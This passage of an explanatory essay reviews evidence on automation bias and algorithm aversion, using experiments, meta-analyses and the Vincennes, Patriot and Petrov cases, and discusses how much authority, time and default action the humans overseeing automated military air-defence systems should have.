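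Since there were only two possible answers, wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is about chance. So the cadets probably had more correct first answers that wrong advice could change, yet they changed fewer of them. The simplest explanation is that the cadets could do the task. Someone who can see that the tail is the wrong shape has more reason to reject bad advice than someone who is guessing. Kahn and colleagues put more emphasis on the academy's military and AI training, though they say they cannot prove that it made the difference. Their statistical model doesn't strongly support either explanation. After controlling for group, neither practice scores nor AI background predicted who would follow wrong advice, though five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill.

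The cadets also paid attention to the adviser's label. On the paper's lower count, they switched after 8.5% of recommendations from a well-tested adviser and 4.6% from one still in testing, while the public barely distinguished the two (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the advice was right about half the time under either label, so its likelihood ratio was 1 and the label was no guide to its accuracy. The cadets received no feedback after the practice rounds, so they could not have discovered this. They relied on an institution's claim that a system had been tested, which is sensible only if the institution is reliable.

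### What a survey of cadets leaves out

The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and 45% of the cadets whom the course director emailed completed it, for a tiny amount of course credit. Nobody was exhausted or afraid, and no commander was waiting for an answer. Each cadet judged ten aircraft in one sitting and received bad advice on four or five of them, whereas a watch officer may go months without meeting a hostile contact. Such frequent errors may have kept the cadets more suspicious of the advice than they would have been with a reliable system.

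The experiment also tested only errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. It did not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The frigate's officer risks an error of omission whenever the display leaves out a track. The cadets and the public also differed in more than their training. Members of the public answered in 2022, in nine countries, and 57% of them were women, compared with 28% of the cadets.

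The earlier and much larger survey, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), gave the task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries that ranged from the United States and Sweden to China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall with knowledge of it, because people who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little overrate it, and those who know a lot understand its limits. The results had roughly this shape. The predicted chance of switching after algorithmic advice was 20% among people with the least AI background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% among those with the most.

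The curve counts people who took good advice together with people who took bad advice, so the fall from 25% to 16% could reflect better judgement or just more stubbornness. A separate breakdown suggests that judgement did improve for some. Among people who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the algorithm's advice rose with AI background from around 50% to nearly 70%. People who got every practice round wrong also switched more often than those with perfect scores, after more than 25% of the algorithm's recommendations compared with 18%.

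### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting machine output that should have been followed, because it came from a machine. It can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Horowitz and Kahn give a contrasting case from 2003, when Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Automated tracking and identification had failed, and the operators' organisation habitually left the automated settings on.

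Kahn and colleagues report that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, at 44% for the cadets and 45% for the public. These figures are probably much too high. They are shares of all the easier rounds with algorithmic advice, and only about half of that advice was correct. If people had rejected correct advice in 45% of these rounds, they would have turned down about nine in ten correct recommendations. The count very likely includes people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. How often people turned down help they needed remains unknown.

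People who refuse a machine's advice might also have refused it from a human. To test this, an experimenter has to offer the same advice from both sources. The West Point experiment did this and found almost no difference. Cadets switched 6.5% of the time when the advice came from an algorithm and 6.1% when it came from an analyst. In the nine-country survey, people followed an analyst more readily than an algorithm when the adviser was described as well tested, but preferred the algorithm when the adviser was described as still in testing.

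### Worse than the better partner

Pooling many experiments gives better evidence that people reject good advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, a machine alone and the two together. It expresses every difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, so that results from different tasks can be compared.

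On average, people and machines together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The losses were in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). In tasks such as writing, the two together seemed to do better than either alone (g = 0.19), although with only 34 results this could have been chance.

People and machine together did better than either alone where people were the stronger partner (g = 0.46), but fell well short of the machine alone where the machine was stronger (g = −0.54). One set of experiments, which used the same design for different tasks, shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the machine alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the machine alone was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of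 the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine.

In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, the person had the final say. For such a system,

combined accuracy = machine's accuracy + wrong outputs corrected − right outputs overturned,

with each term a share of all cases. Someone who accepted everything would have scored exactly 73% on the hotel reviews. To finish at 69%, people must have overturned more right answers than wrong ones, by four cases in every hundred. Automation bias alone can never bring a pair below the machine's own level. So when a combination does worse than a machine that was the stronger partner, the cause has to be people overturning correct outputs. They may have done this out of distrust of machines or confidence in themselves, and the totals do not distinguish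 the two.

Governments have concentrated on reducing automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machine advice. Under an international declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, states should train personnel to reduce this bias. A United Nations group on autonomous weapons proposed similar wording in 2025. Training that only makes people more suspicious of machine advice could lead them to reject more good recommendations.

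The comparison with the better partner is demanding, because a designer has to choose a partner before seeing the scores. The losses may also have been fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023.

Later evidence does not support that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely new studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but they did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results allow the second comparison, because most of the experiments never measured the AI by itself. An organisation that runs a trial without testing the software alone can learn whether its staff do better with the software,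 but not whether the staff add anything to it.

AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may contain undetected errors. The analysis found better results where people and machines divided the work instead of both answering the whole question. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned the parts in advance. On the frigate, assigning the parts would mean leaving the track to the software and having the officer find out whether a jet is due. But the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and nobody has yet shown that the division caused the improvement.

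### Adjustments that make things worse

A person who often changes the machine's output may still add nothing useful. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, most of them students in Zurich, to predict how American high school pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw a short profile of each pupil and chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that both sources were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The experimenters also matched the estimates so that the two sources differed by at most two percentiles for any pupil.

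One group had to submit the model's estimate unchanged, and they chose to use the model 66% of the time. The other group could adjust the estimate first, and they chose the model seven percentage points more often. The second group was also more confident in the results, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41. But their predictions were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4.

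Participants changed 63% of the estimates, but they changed the worst ones less often than the others (60% against 64%), and by less when they did (9.6 percentiles against 11.3). They were no better at correcting the model's large errors than another person's. An auditor who saw the 63% figure in a log might still take it as proof of independent judgement.

One likely reason is that the participants had only the profile the model had used, so they were no better placed than the model to predict that a pupil would do far better than it suggested. This is the problem of shared evidence again. A reviewer with no information of their own can change an answer but has no good basis for improving it. An experienced teacher who knew the pupil might have done better. The loss was also small, at 0.6 of a percentile, and participants did not learn the right answers as they went along.

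### Why people miss what is on the screen

Psychologists began to study these errors in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, as computers took over navigation and fault detection. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed. They described automation bias as using a machine's cues instead of actively seeking information. Skitka then ran simpler experiments with students to find out how the errors arise.

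*Automation*, Skitka's 1998 report for NASA, describes the first experiment, in which 80 students steered a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Its users knew that it could fail and that the gauges were always right. Even so, they missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students with no aid missed 0.18 of the same six. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They relied on the aid this much even though they underestimated it, thinking on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

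A follow-up experiment showed that the errors probably came from people not looking at the gauges. Skitka asked 70 students to imagine being a pilot with an engine on fire. The computer indicated the first engine and the gauges indicated the second. This time the students could see both indications side by side, with a figure for how often each was right. They followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. If the earlier errors had come from trusting computers over gauges, the same bias should have appeared here. The written scenario put no pressure on the students, and people under real workload might treat conflicting evidence differently. Still, the result is a reason to show the airport's reply next to the word "hostile" on the frigate's display, instead of leaving the officer to find it.

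### Advice before or after judgement

People who see the machine's answer first may never form their own. Many public agencies nevertheless show officials the machine's answer first. In Catalonia's prisons, a program called RisCanvi rates the risk that an inmate will reoffend, and an official then confirms or changes the rating. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that officials disagree with the program only 3.2% of the time.

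Agudo and colleagues tested whether the timing of machine advice matters. Participants in Spain read witness statements and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. One group saw an AI system's assessment first, and the other gave their own judgement first. In the first experiment, with 150 people, the system was right about two cases and then contradicted the evidence in the third. Across both experiments, wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging. The system was fictitious and the participants were members of the public, so the experiments cannot show how large the effect would be among prison officials.

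Earlier studies that Agudo and colleagues review support the finding. In one by Buçinca and colleagues, people had to identify which ingredient in a meal had the most carbohydrate. When the AI was wrong, those who had answered before seeing its suggestion did better and followed it less, though it still influenced them. Green and Chen asked people to estimate the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who gave an estimate, saw the algorithm's and then gave a second one were the most accurate.

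People who commit to an answer before seeing the machine's may keep it even when the machine is right. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw a program's prediction, which they knew to be right 68% of the time. Few changed their minds. Whether that was a mistake depends on how accurate their own predictions were.

In both the West Point and nine-country experiments, participants answered before they saw the advice. Their error rates therefore come from the order that better protects people from bad advice, and the cadets might have followed more of the algorithm's mistakes if they had seen its answer first. On the frigate, the officer could judge first without taking extra time, by calling the airport and recording a first opinion during the 80 seconds the software needs to reach a recommendation.

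### Explanations, confidence displays and training

In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average, though designers often hope that they will help people use a machine's advice better. The 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI, compared with working alone, when its advice came with an explanation. This does not show that explanations helped people reject the AI's errors, because if the AI is more accurate than they are, an explanation that merely persuades them to agree will also raise their scores.

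*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 2024 data and suggests that explanations might help when people also get feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions with this feedback, and the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. When people had explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the person and the machine alone (g = −0.31). When they had both, it seemed to do better (g = 0.30), although that estimate comes from 24 results and is compatible with no gain. A benefit from feedback makes sense, since people can learn which explanations accompany wrong answers only by finding out which answers were wrong. But no study in the set assigned feedback at random, so something else about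 those experiments may explain the difference.

Air defence provides little of this feedback, so a navy would have to supply it through exercises. Sele and Chugunova withheld feedback from their participants because it is often unavailable in practice.

Statements about reliability have had mixed results. Skitka's students used them well when both sources came with one and the sources clearly disagreed. The cadets also used them, although the statements were uninformative. Telling people once, at the start, that an aid can fail was not enough to make them check the gauges.

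Skitka also tested several remedies with 144 students working alone or in pairs. Those told, as usual, that they could check the aid against the gauges followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong instructions. Those told that they must check followed 3.31, a difference small enough to be chance. Those told about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed 2.59. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction didn't help, and neither did a second crew member, although that person also had multiplication problems to solve. None of the remedies reduced the number of events that people missed when the aid was silent.

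The training that worked explained how people go wrong, but people who received it still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. The training was a short briefing just before the task, and the experiment did not test how long the benefit lasts. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from longer training, but only an experiment that gave the training to some cadets and not others could confirm it.

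### Whether better machines make people less watchful

Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied between high and low. This only partly supports the intuitive claim that people stop checking a machine that is nearly always right, because the two aids differed in steadiness as well as accuracy. A bad spell reminds users that an aid can fail, so steady mediocre performance might make people just as complacent.

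People do not always become less vigilant when they oversee a machine. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes design workshops with psychologists and computer scientists in which many participants rechecked every grade an AI had given to student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each, and found the approach ineffective and frustrating. It seems unlikely that anyone would keep this up for long with a system that is seldom wrong.

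Suppose that watchfulness does decline. The system as a whole may still improve. If a machine is wrong in a share e of cases and the reviewer catches a share c of its errors, the share of errors that gets through is

e × (1 − c),

leaving aside any right answers that the reviewer overturns. With a machine that is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer who catches 60% of its errors, 4% get through. If a new machine is wrong 5% of the time, the result is worse only if the reviewer now catches fewer than 20%. If it is wrong less than 4% of the time, the result is better even if the reviewer catches nothing. Skitka's first experiment had this pattern. The students with the aid were much less watchful, yet they responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the students without it.

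But this calculation treats all errors as equal. On the frigate, the few errors that remain may be the worst ones, such as mistaking an airliner for a missile because it happens to behave like one. If shooting down a harmless aircraft is ten times as bad as missing a hostile one, a better machine with an inattentive officer could make fewer mistakes and still do more harm.

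## Setting the human's authority, time and default

The software's few remaining errors may be its worst, so the frigate's officer has to be able to catch them. Seating someone at the screen does not ensure that. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers who add a person to an automated process rarely say what the person is for, so nobody can tell whether the addition worked. They list nine possible jobs. The person might correct errors, take over when the machine fails, give reasons for the decision, protect the dignity of the people it affects, or take responsibility for it. The person might also be there to slow the process down, help users deal with the machine, preserve a human job, or just show that somebody has done something.

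These jobs need different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains decisions needs to understand how the machine reached them, but doesn't need the power to change them. A "liability sponge", who is there to absorb blame, only has to be present. An officer whose job is to slow things down could do it well without ever disagreeing with the software, but the delay would endanger the ship in a missile attack.

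The frigate's officer is there to correct errors, but requiring human review does not guarantee that most errors get corrected. In Michigan, a program accused people of unemployment fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without anyone looking at the cases. Crootof and colleagues cite an audit that found 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewers seem to have helped a great deal, unless they got the easier cases, but the program could have complied with a rule that only required review and still made false accusations at the lower rate.

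Crootof and colleagues think it can be fair to hold a person responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. The system's designer largely determines how much power, information and time the person will have before they start work.

### What happens if nobody acts

Crews of the Patriot, the US Army's main missile-defence system, can choose whether it fires by default. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

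The default should be whatever action the machine's evidence would justify by itself, because that is the only evidence available if the operator stays silent. On the frigate, a flag from the sensor means a 19% chance that the contact is hostile, far below the 91% required for firing, so the default should be to hold fire. If forty tracks rise together from a known launch site and the probability is 99%, the default should be to launch.

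Patriot's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how the answer can depend on the type of target. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts eleven engagements by American units. Nine destroyed Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado, which the system had labelled an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars), and an American F-18, which it had labelled a ballistic missile. The label "ballistic missile" was therefore right in nine of ten engagements, while "anti-radiation missile" was wrong in the only engagement that relied on it. Eleven cases are far too few to give reliable rates, and they leave out any labels that crews ignored, but they are a reason to ask for a separate default for each label.

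The F-18 was lost partly because an order unintentionally changed the default from holding fire to firing. After the Tornado accident, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had crews keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired at the false track, and its missile hit the F-18.

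An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and attributed the board's view to hindsight. Whatever the officer deserved, the design let one order both prepare a weapon and remove the last obstacle to its use. Separate controls for the two, and a display that shows what will happen if nobody acts, would have made the mistake much harder to make.

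Switching to manual is not always the cautious choice either. Crootof and colleagues describe how, in 2017, the captain of the American destroyer *John S. McCain* put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode. The captain did not know that this removed safeguards and let crew members transfer the steering between stations without noticing. The ship collided with another vessel and ten sailors died.

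### Who prevails in a disagreement

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft. An operator on the ship picked up an identification signal of the kind used by Iranian F-14 fighters and attributed it to the airliner. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), the operator had left the receiver set to the area around the airfield while the airliner flew on. The signal could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Minutes later, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. It was climbing, as the petty officer's own console would have shown. The captain fired two missiles, which killed all 290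 people aboard.

The case is a poor example of algorithm aversion. The official findings do not support Kahn and colleagues' view that the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis, the ship's combat system. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. It had measured the airliner's height and course correctly, and the crew misreported one of those measurements. They also relied too heavily on a machine reading, the fighter's signal, which belonged to some other aircraft.

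The investigators believed that a captain relying on the system's data alone "might not have engaged". Their superiors disagreed about how much the false report of a descent had mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked.

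Stanislav Petrov faced the opposite problem, a false alarm from a machine. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* records that on 26 September 1983 he was duty officer at the command centre of Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting nuclear missile launches. The computer reported one American missile and then four more. Petrov could not launch anything, but he had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he judged that it was not. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as a launch, and that the program meant to filter out such errors had failed.

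Petrov spoke of a "funny feeling in my gut", but he also had good reasons. According to the magazine Physics Today, he expected a real first strike to involve a barrage of missiles, distrusted the satellite system, and knew that the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. If he was right about the barrage, an alarm showing only a few missiles could even be evidence against an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a real attack would appear as only five missiles one time in 1,000, while a fault would produce the same alarm on one quiet night in 100. The likelihood ratio of the alarm is then 0.001 / 0.01, or 0.1, so the alarm cuts the odds of an attack to a tenth of what they were.

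The table shows what would have followed if either side had always prevailed.

| Case | Machine's output | People's conclusion | Person always prevails | Machine always prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Climbing aircraft, type unknown | Fighter descending to attack | Airliner destroyed | Perhaps no launch |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | The same, on the machine's word | Tornado destroyed | Tornado destroyed |
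| Petrov, 1983 | Five nuclear missiles | False alarm | No attack reported | Attack reported |

Always following the person's judgement would have worked only in Petrov's case, and always following the machine would have worked, at best, only for the *Vincennes*. Neither rule would have prevented the Tornado shootdown, because the Patriot crew and the machine agreed. Requiring both to agree before firing would have worked for Petrov, and perhaps for the *Vincennes* if someone had compared the spoken reports with the screen. It would not have helped the Tornado, because the Patriot crew was only repeating the machine's judgement.

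A rule of holding fire whenever anyone has doubts would have worked in Petrov's case, and it might have saved the airliner, since one officer on the *Vincennes* suggested that the aircraft could be a commercial flight. It would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew trusted the label. All three cases are also false alarms, so they make restraint look safer than it is. The crew of the *Vincennes* had in mind the American frigate *Stark*, which an Iraqi aircraft had attacked by mistake the year before. After that attack, American commanders told their captains that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them.

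A better rule is that sensors should prevail on what they measure directly, such as altitude, while people should be able to prevail on what the measurements mean. On the *Vincennes*, no spoken report should have been able to override the radar altitude. In the Tornado case, "anti-radiation missile" was an inference from a flight path and a missing reply, so a crew who knew where friendly aircraft were returning should have been free to reject it. A satellite can detect a flash, but recognising a first strike requires an understanding of American strategy.

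This rule is incomplete because someone also has to check which object a measurement belongs to. On the *Vincennes*, a real signal from a fighter was attributed to the wrong aircraft.

### What else the person can see

Authority to disagree is of little use to someone who sees no reason to use it. The captain of the *Vincennes* followed the battle on large screens that could not show altitude, so he relied on others to report it. The senior air-defence officer had the altitude on a console but never looked, and later said there had been no reason to doubt colleagues who had always been reliable. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, though Crowe noted that they may not have reached that view independently.

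The captain also asked a superior on another ship for permission to fire, and got it on condition that he warn the aircraft first. The superior had no usable live data link and could not check anything the *Vincennes* reported. The approval therefore rested entirely on the *Vincennes*'s mistake and had a likelihood ratio of 1.

Two other checks failed for more ordinary reasons. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that a sailor looked for the flight in the published schedule but did not find it, partly because the control room was dark, the schedule involved a change of time zone, and the flight was late. The ship also sent nine radio warnings, five on a military frequency. The airliner's pilots were probably too busy with air traffic control to monitor the civil distress frequency, and the wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant. The crew took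 the silence as a sign that the aircraft was hostile. But if, say, 90% of attackers and 70% of airliners ignore such calls, silence has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 in favour of an attacker.

The Patriot battery that the Tornado encountered had almost no information about the rest of the air war. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit. Nobody had loaded the codes for a simple identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The aircraft's encrypted identification system had probably lost power without any warning to the crew. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the battery recognise a friendly aircraft.

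That picture would have included the number of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared some 41,000 coalition flights with nine ballistic-missile engagements, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. With so many flights, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen at least once. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified some tracks, but Hawley found in the 2007 review that this information did not reach the crews' training. The crews therefore had no way of knowing how far to trust a label.

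People can also mislead one another without any machine error. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading an American platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised fire, which wounded two American soldiers. Several reports of movement may show that someone is there without helping to identify them. A person who has to approve an attack therefore needs evidence that distinguishes a target from a friend, such as a flight plan or the position of the neighbouring platoon.

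### How long the person has

The time left for judgement is often much less than the time until impact. Take an invented missile that flies at 1 kilometre a second, which a ship detects at 30 kilometres. That leaves 30 seconds before any processing. For an interceptor, the calculation is

time to decide = (detection range − interception range) / missile speed − processing time − interceptor's flight time.

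If the ship must destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away, it has 25 seconds from detection before the missile gets that close. The software takes 8 seconds to form and classify a track, and the interceptor takes 5 seconds to reach the missile, so the officer has 25 − 8 − 5 = 12 seconds to decide. Detecting the missile at 60 kilometres would add 30 seconds, whereas faster software could add at most 8.

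The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence inquiry concluded that if they had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. This suggests that crews should wait until the last moment when an interceptor will still work, because new evidence keeps arriving. But a ship that fires late may have no time for a second shot if the first misses.

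Waiting also doesn't help if nobody checks anything in the meantime. The captain of the *Vincennes* had told superiors that the ship would fire at 20 miles, but waited until the aircraft was about half that distance away. The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the threat and deciding to fire, ample time to read an altitude. But the captain was directing a gun battle, one of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had made the ship heel sharply. The captain had delegated the air picture to the senior air-defence officer, who was also relaying reports by radio. A realistic estimate of the time available includes only the seconds in which someone is free to check, and the simplest way to gain some is to give one officer no other job.

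Lists of ground targets allow much more time, but there may be a great many of them, as the pace of AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran has shown. Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 proposed targets in a day and has 40 reviewers who each work 12 hours. That is 28,800 minutes of work, or about 29 minutes per target. If two people review each target independently, each review gets about 14 minutes.

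These averages make no allowance for meals, handovers or waiting for an answer from another office. If these take a fifth of the day, each of two independent reviews gets about 11.5 minutes. Targets may also arrive in bursts. If 600 arrive within four hours and all 40 reviewers are on duty, each target gets 16 minutes, or 8 for each of two reviews.

A commander can instead start by deciding how long a proper review takes. If a review takes an hour and every target needs two, then 1,000 targets require 2,000 hours, or 167 reviewers working 12 hours each. With only 40 reviewers, the headquarters can properly review 240 targets a day. The other 760 have to wait, because going ahead with them that day would mean cutting the reviews short to get through the list.

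Reviewers can also divide their time unevenly. If 800 of the 1,000 targets are easy and take 10 minutes each, the remaining 200 can have 104 minutes each. This is sensible if a person decides which targets are difficult. If the software sorts them, a target that it gets wrong with high confidence will be among the 800 and get only 10 minutes of review.

### What a refusal costs

Petrov was right but did not benefit from it. RFE/RL reports that his superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him over paperwork and reassigned him. Petrov believed he was treated this way because the false alarm had embarrassed senior officers and scientists. He also believed that nobody would have objected if he had reported an attack.

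The *Vincennes*'s officers faced slight consequences for wrongly firing. The investigation recommended no action against anyone. Crist issued the air-defence officer a private letter of censure for failing to check the information, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. Crowe reasonably defended the captain by arguing that captains in combat have to act on the weight of the evidence before they can resolve every contradiction. But other officers could see that a captain who fired in error had kept his reputation, and they all knew what had happened to the *Stark*.

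The navy's firing threshold is 91%, but an officer whose career would suffer ten times as much from a miss as from a wrongful engagement has a private threshold of 1/11, or 9%. The sensor's flag, at 19%, falls between the two, so the officer should hold fire under the navy's values but has a personal interest in launching. Such an officer could have full legal authority and plenty of time to refuse, and still almost never do so.

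The Patriot crews had similar reasons to go along with the machine, because they were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Protecting every refusal from scrutiny would create the opposite problem, because refusing would become the safe choice for the officer even when a missile was on its way. It would be better to review a sample of both launches and refusals, and to judge each by what the person could have known at the time.

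### The case for openly automatic defence

Sometimes a person won't have enough time to decide, however well the screens and incentives are designed. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and an officer needs 12 seconds to judge each one, the officer can judge only five. If every launch needs approval, either the other 15 missiles get through or the officer approves those launches without checking them. Hawley accepts that near-autonomous operation is clearly necessary against such a saturation attack, and also warns that some operators distrust the automation so much that they supervise it too closely for it to work as it should.

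The strongest argument for openly automatic defence is that the alternative is often automatic too, but slower and misleading. An approval that nobody has time to consider adds seconds of delay and corrects no errors. It also lets an organisation report that a human decided, which removes some of the pressure to improve the classifier or restrict where it operates. If the mode is openly automatic, the decision to use it clearly belongs to the commander who switched it on. Most of the usual objections to killing by machine also do not apply when the target is a missile. Crootof and colleagues write that incoming missiles have "no particular dignitary claim" to a human decision. They cite a 2016 count by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, which found that more than thirty states had air, rocket or missile defences with automatic modes under human supervision.

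Patriot's results in 2003 support part of this case. The Defense Science Board reported that Patriot units, under a largely automatic protocol, engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and the missiles caused no damage or deaths. After the F-18 accident, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No more ballistic missiles came after that order, but Hawley writes that it took Patriot out of the fight, because permission could not have arrived fast enough to stop one.

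A missile has no claim to a human decision, but the crew of an aircraft mistaken for one does. The crews of the Tornado and the F-18 died because their aircraft were labelled as missiles. The Defense Science Board concluded that operators needed more control over what a Patriot battery does. An Army briefing went further and recommended running the systems manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

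More control helps only if the operators know how to use it. According to Hawley, the Pentagon had long required "positive human control" over such systems without clearly defining it, and organisations felt they met the requirement with little more than a "warm body" at the console. Hawley argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever its mode. When the crew has no time or no evidence of its own, it makes more sense to let the machine fire and to control the conditions under which it may do so.

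### Limits set in advance

A commander who switches on an automatic defence can still decide where it operates, for how long, against what, and how it stops. Baum and Laux call this "anticipatory" control.

The safety of an automatic mode depends partly on where it is used. Patriot's automatic mode was based on logic from Safeguard, which the United States built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no airliners. Patriot operated in much busier air. Ramos suggests that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, but not in close ground combat. The *Vincennes* case shows that structured airspace can be dangerous too. Eighteen commercial air routes crossed the Persian Gulf and covered at least half of its navigable waters.

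Both the Army briefing and the Defense Science Board recommended safe areas or return corridors for friendly aircraft. An enemy can also use a corridor, as Crowe pointed out, so a ship cannot assume that everything inside one is harmless. A minimum altitude is harder to exploit, at least for an attacker who needs to come in low. The *Vincennes* investigation recommended that airliners climb to 25,000 feet over land before crossing the Gulf, because ships would be unlikely to see an aircraft at that height as a threat. Air traffic control had assigned Flight 655 an altitude of 14,000 feet. A minimum altitude protects people only if airlines know about it and can comply.

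The risk to friendly aircraft grows with every hour in which a battery is free to fire. In 2003 there were two wrongful engagements in about 41,000 flights over 30 days. If misclassifications were spread evenly over the day, allowing the batteries to fire for only one hour in 24, during missile warnings, would have cut the expected number from 2 to about 0.08, or one in every twelve wars of that length. Permission that expires unless a commander renews it also makes someone reconsider whether the danger that justified it still exists.

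**Target type.** The British inquiry found that the Patriot software defined anti-radiation missiles broadly enough to cover the many kinds available worldwide. The Tornado fitted that definition when it began descending towards its base. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Narrow criteria may miss a weapon that nobody knew the enemy had, so someone has to compare that risk with the number of friendly aircraft that broad criteria would misidentify as missiles.

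**Shutdown.** A commander needs to know who can stop the system, how long stopping takes, and whether a stop order also stops missiles already in the air. The hardest choice is what a battery should do when it loses contact with headquarters. If it stops firing, an enemy can disarm it by jamming its radio. If it keeps firing, it risks shooting down a friendly aircraft, as the battery that destroyed the Tornado did. One compromise is to let an isolated battery keep firing at ballistic missiles, which few aircraft resemble, but not at anti-radiation missiles, which a landing aircraft can resemble closely. That would have saved the Tornado but not the F-18, because the track that led to the F-18's destruction was labelled a ballistic missile.

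## Testing and recording whether the human decided

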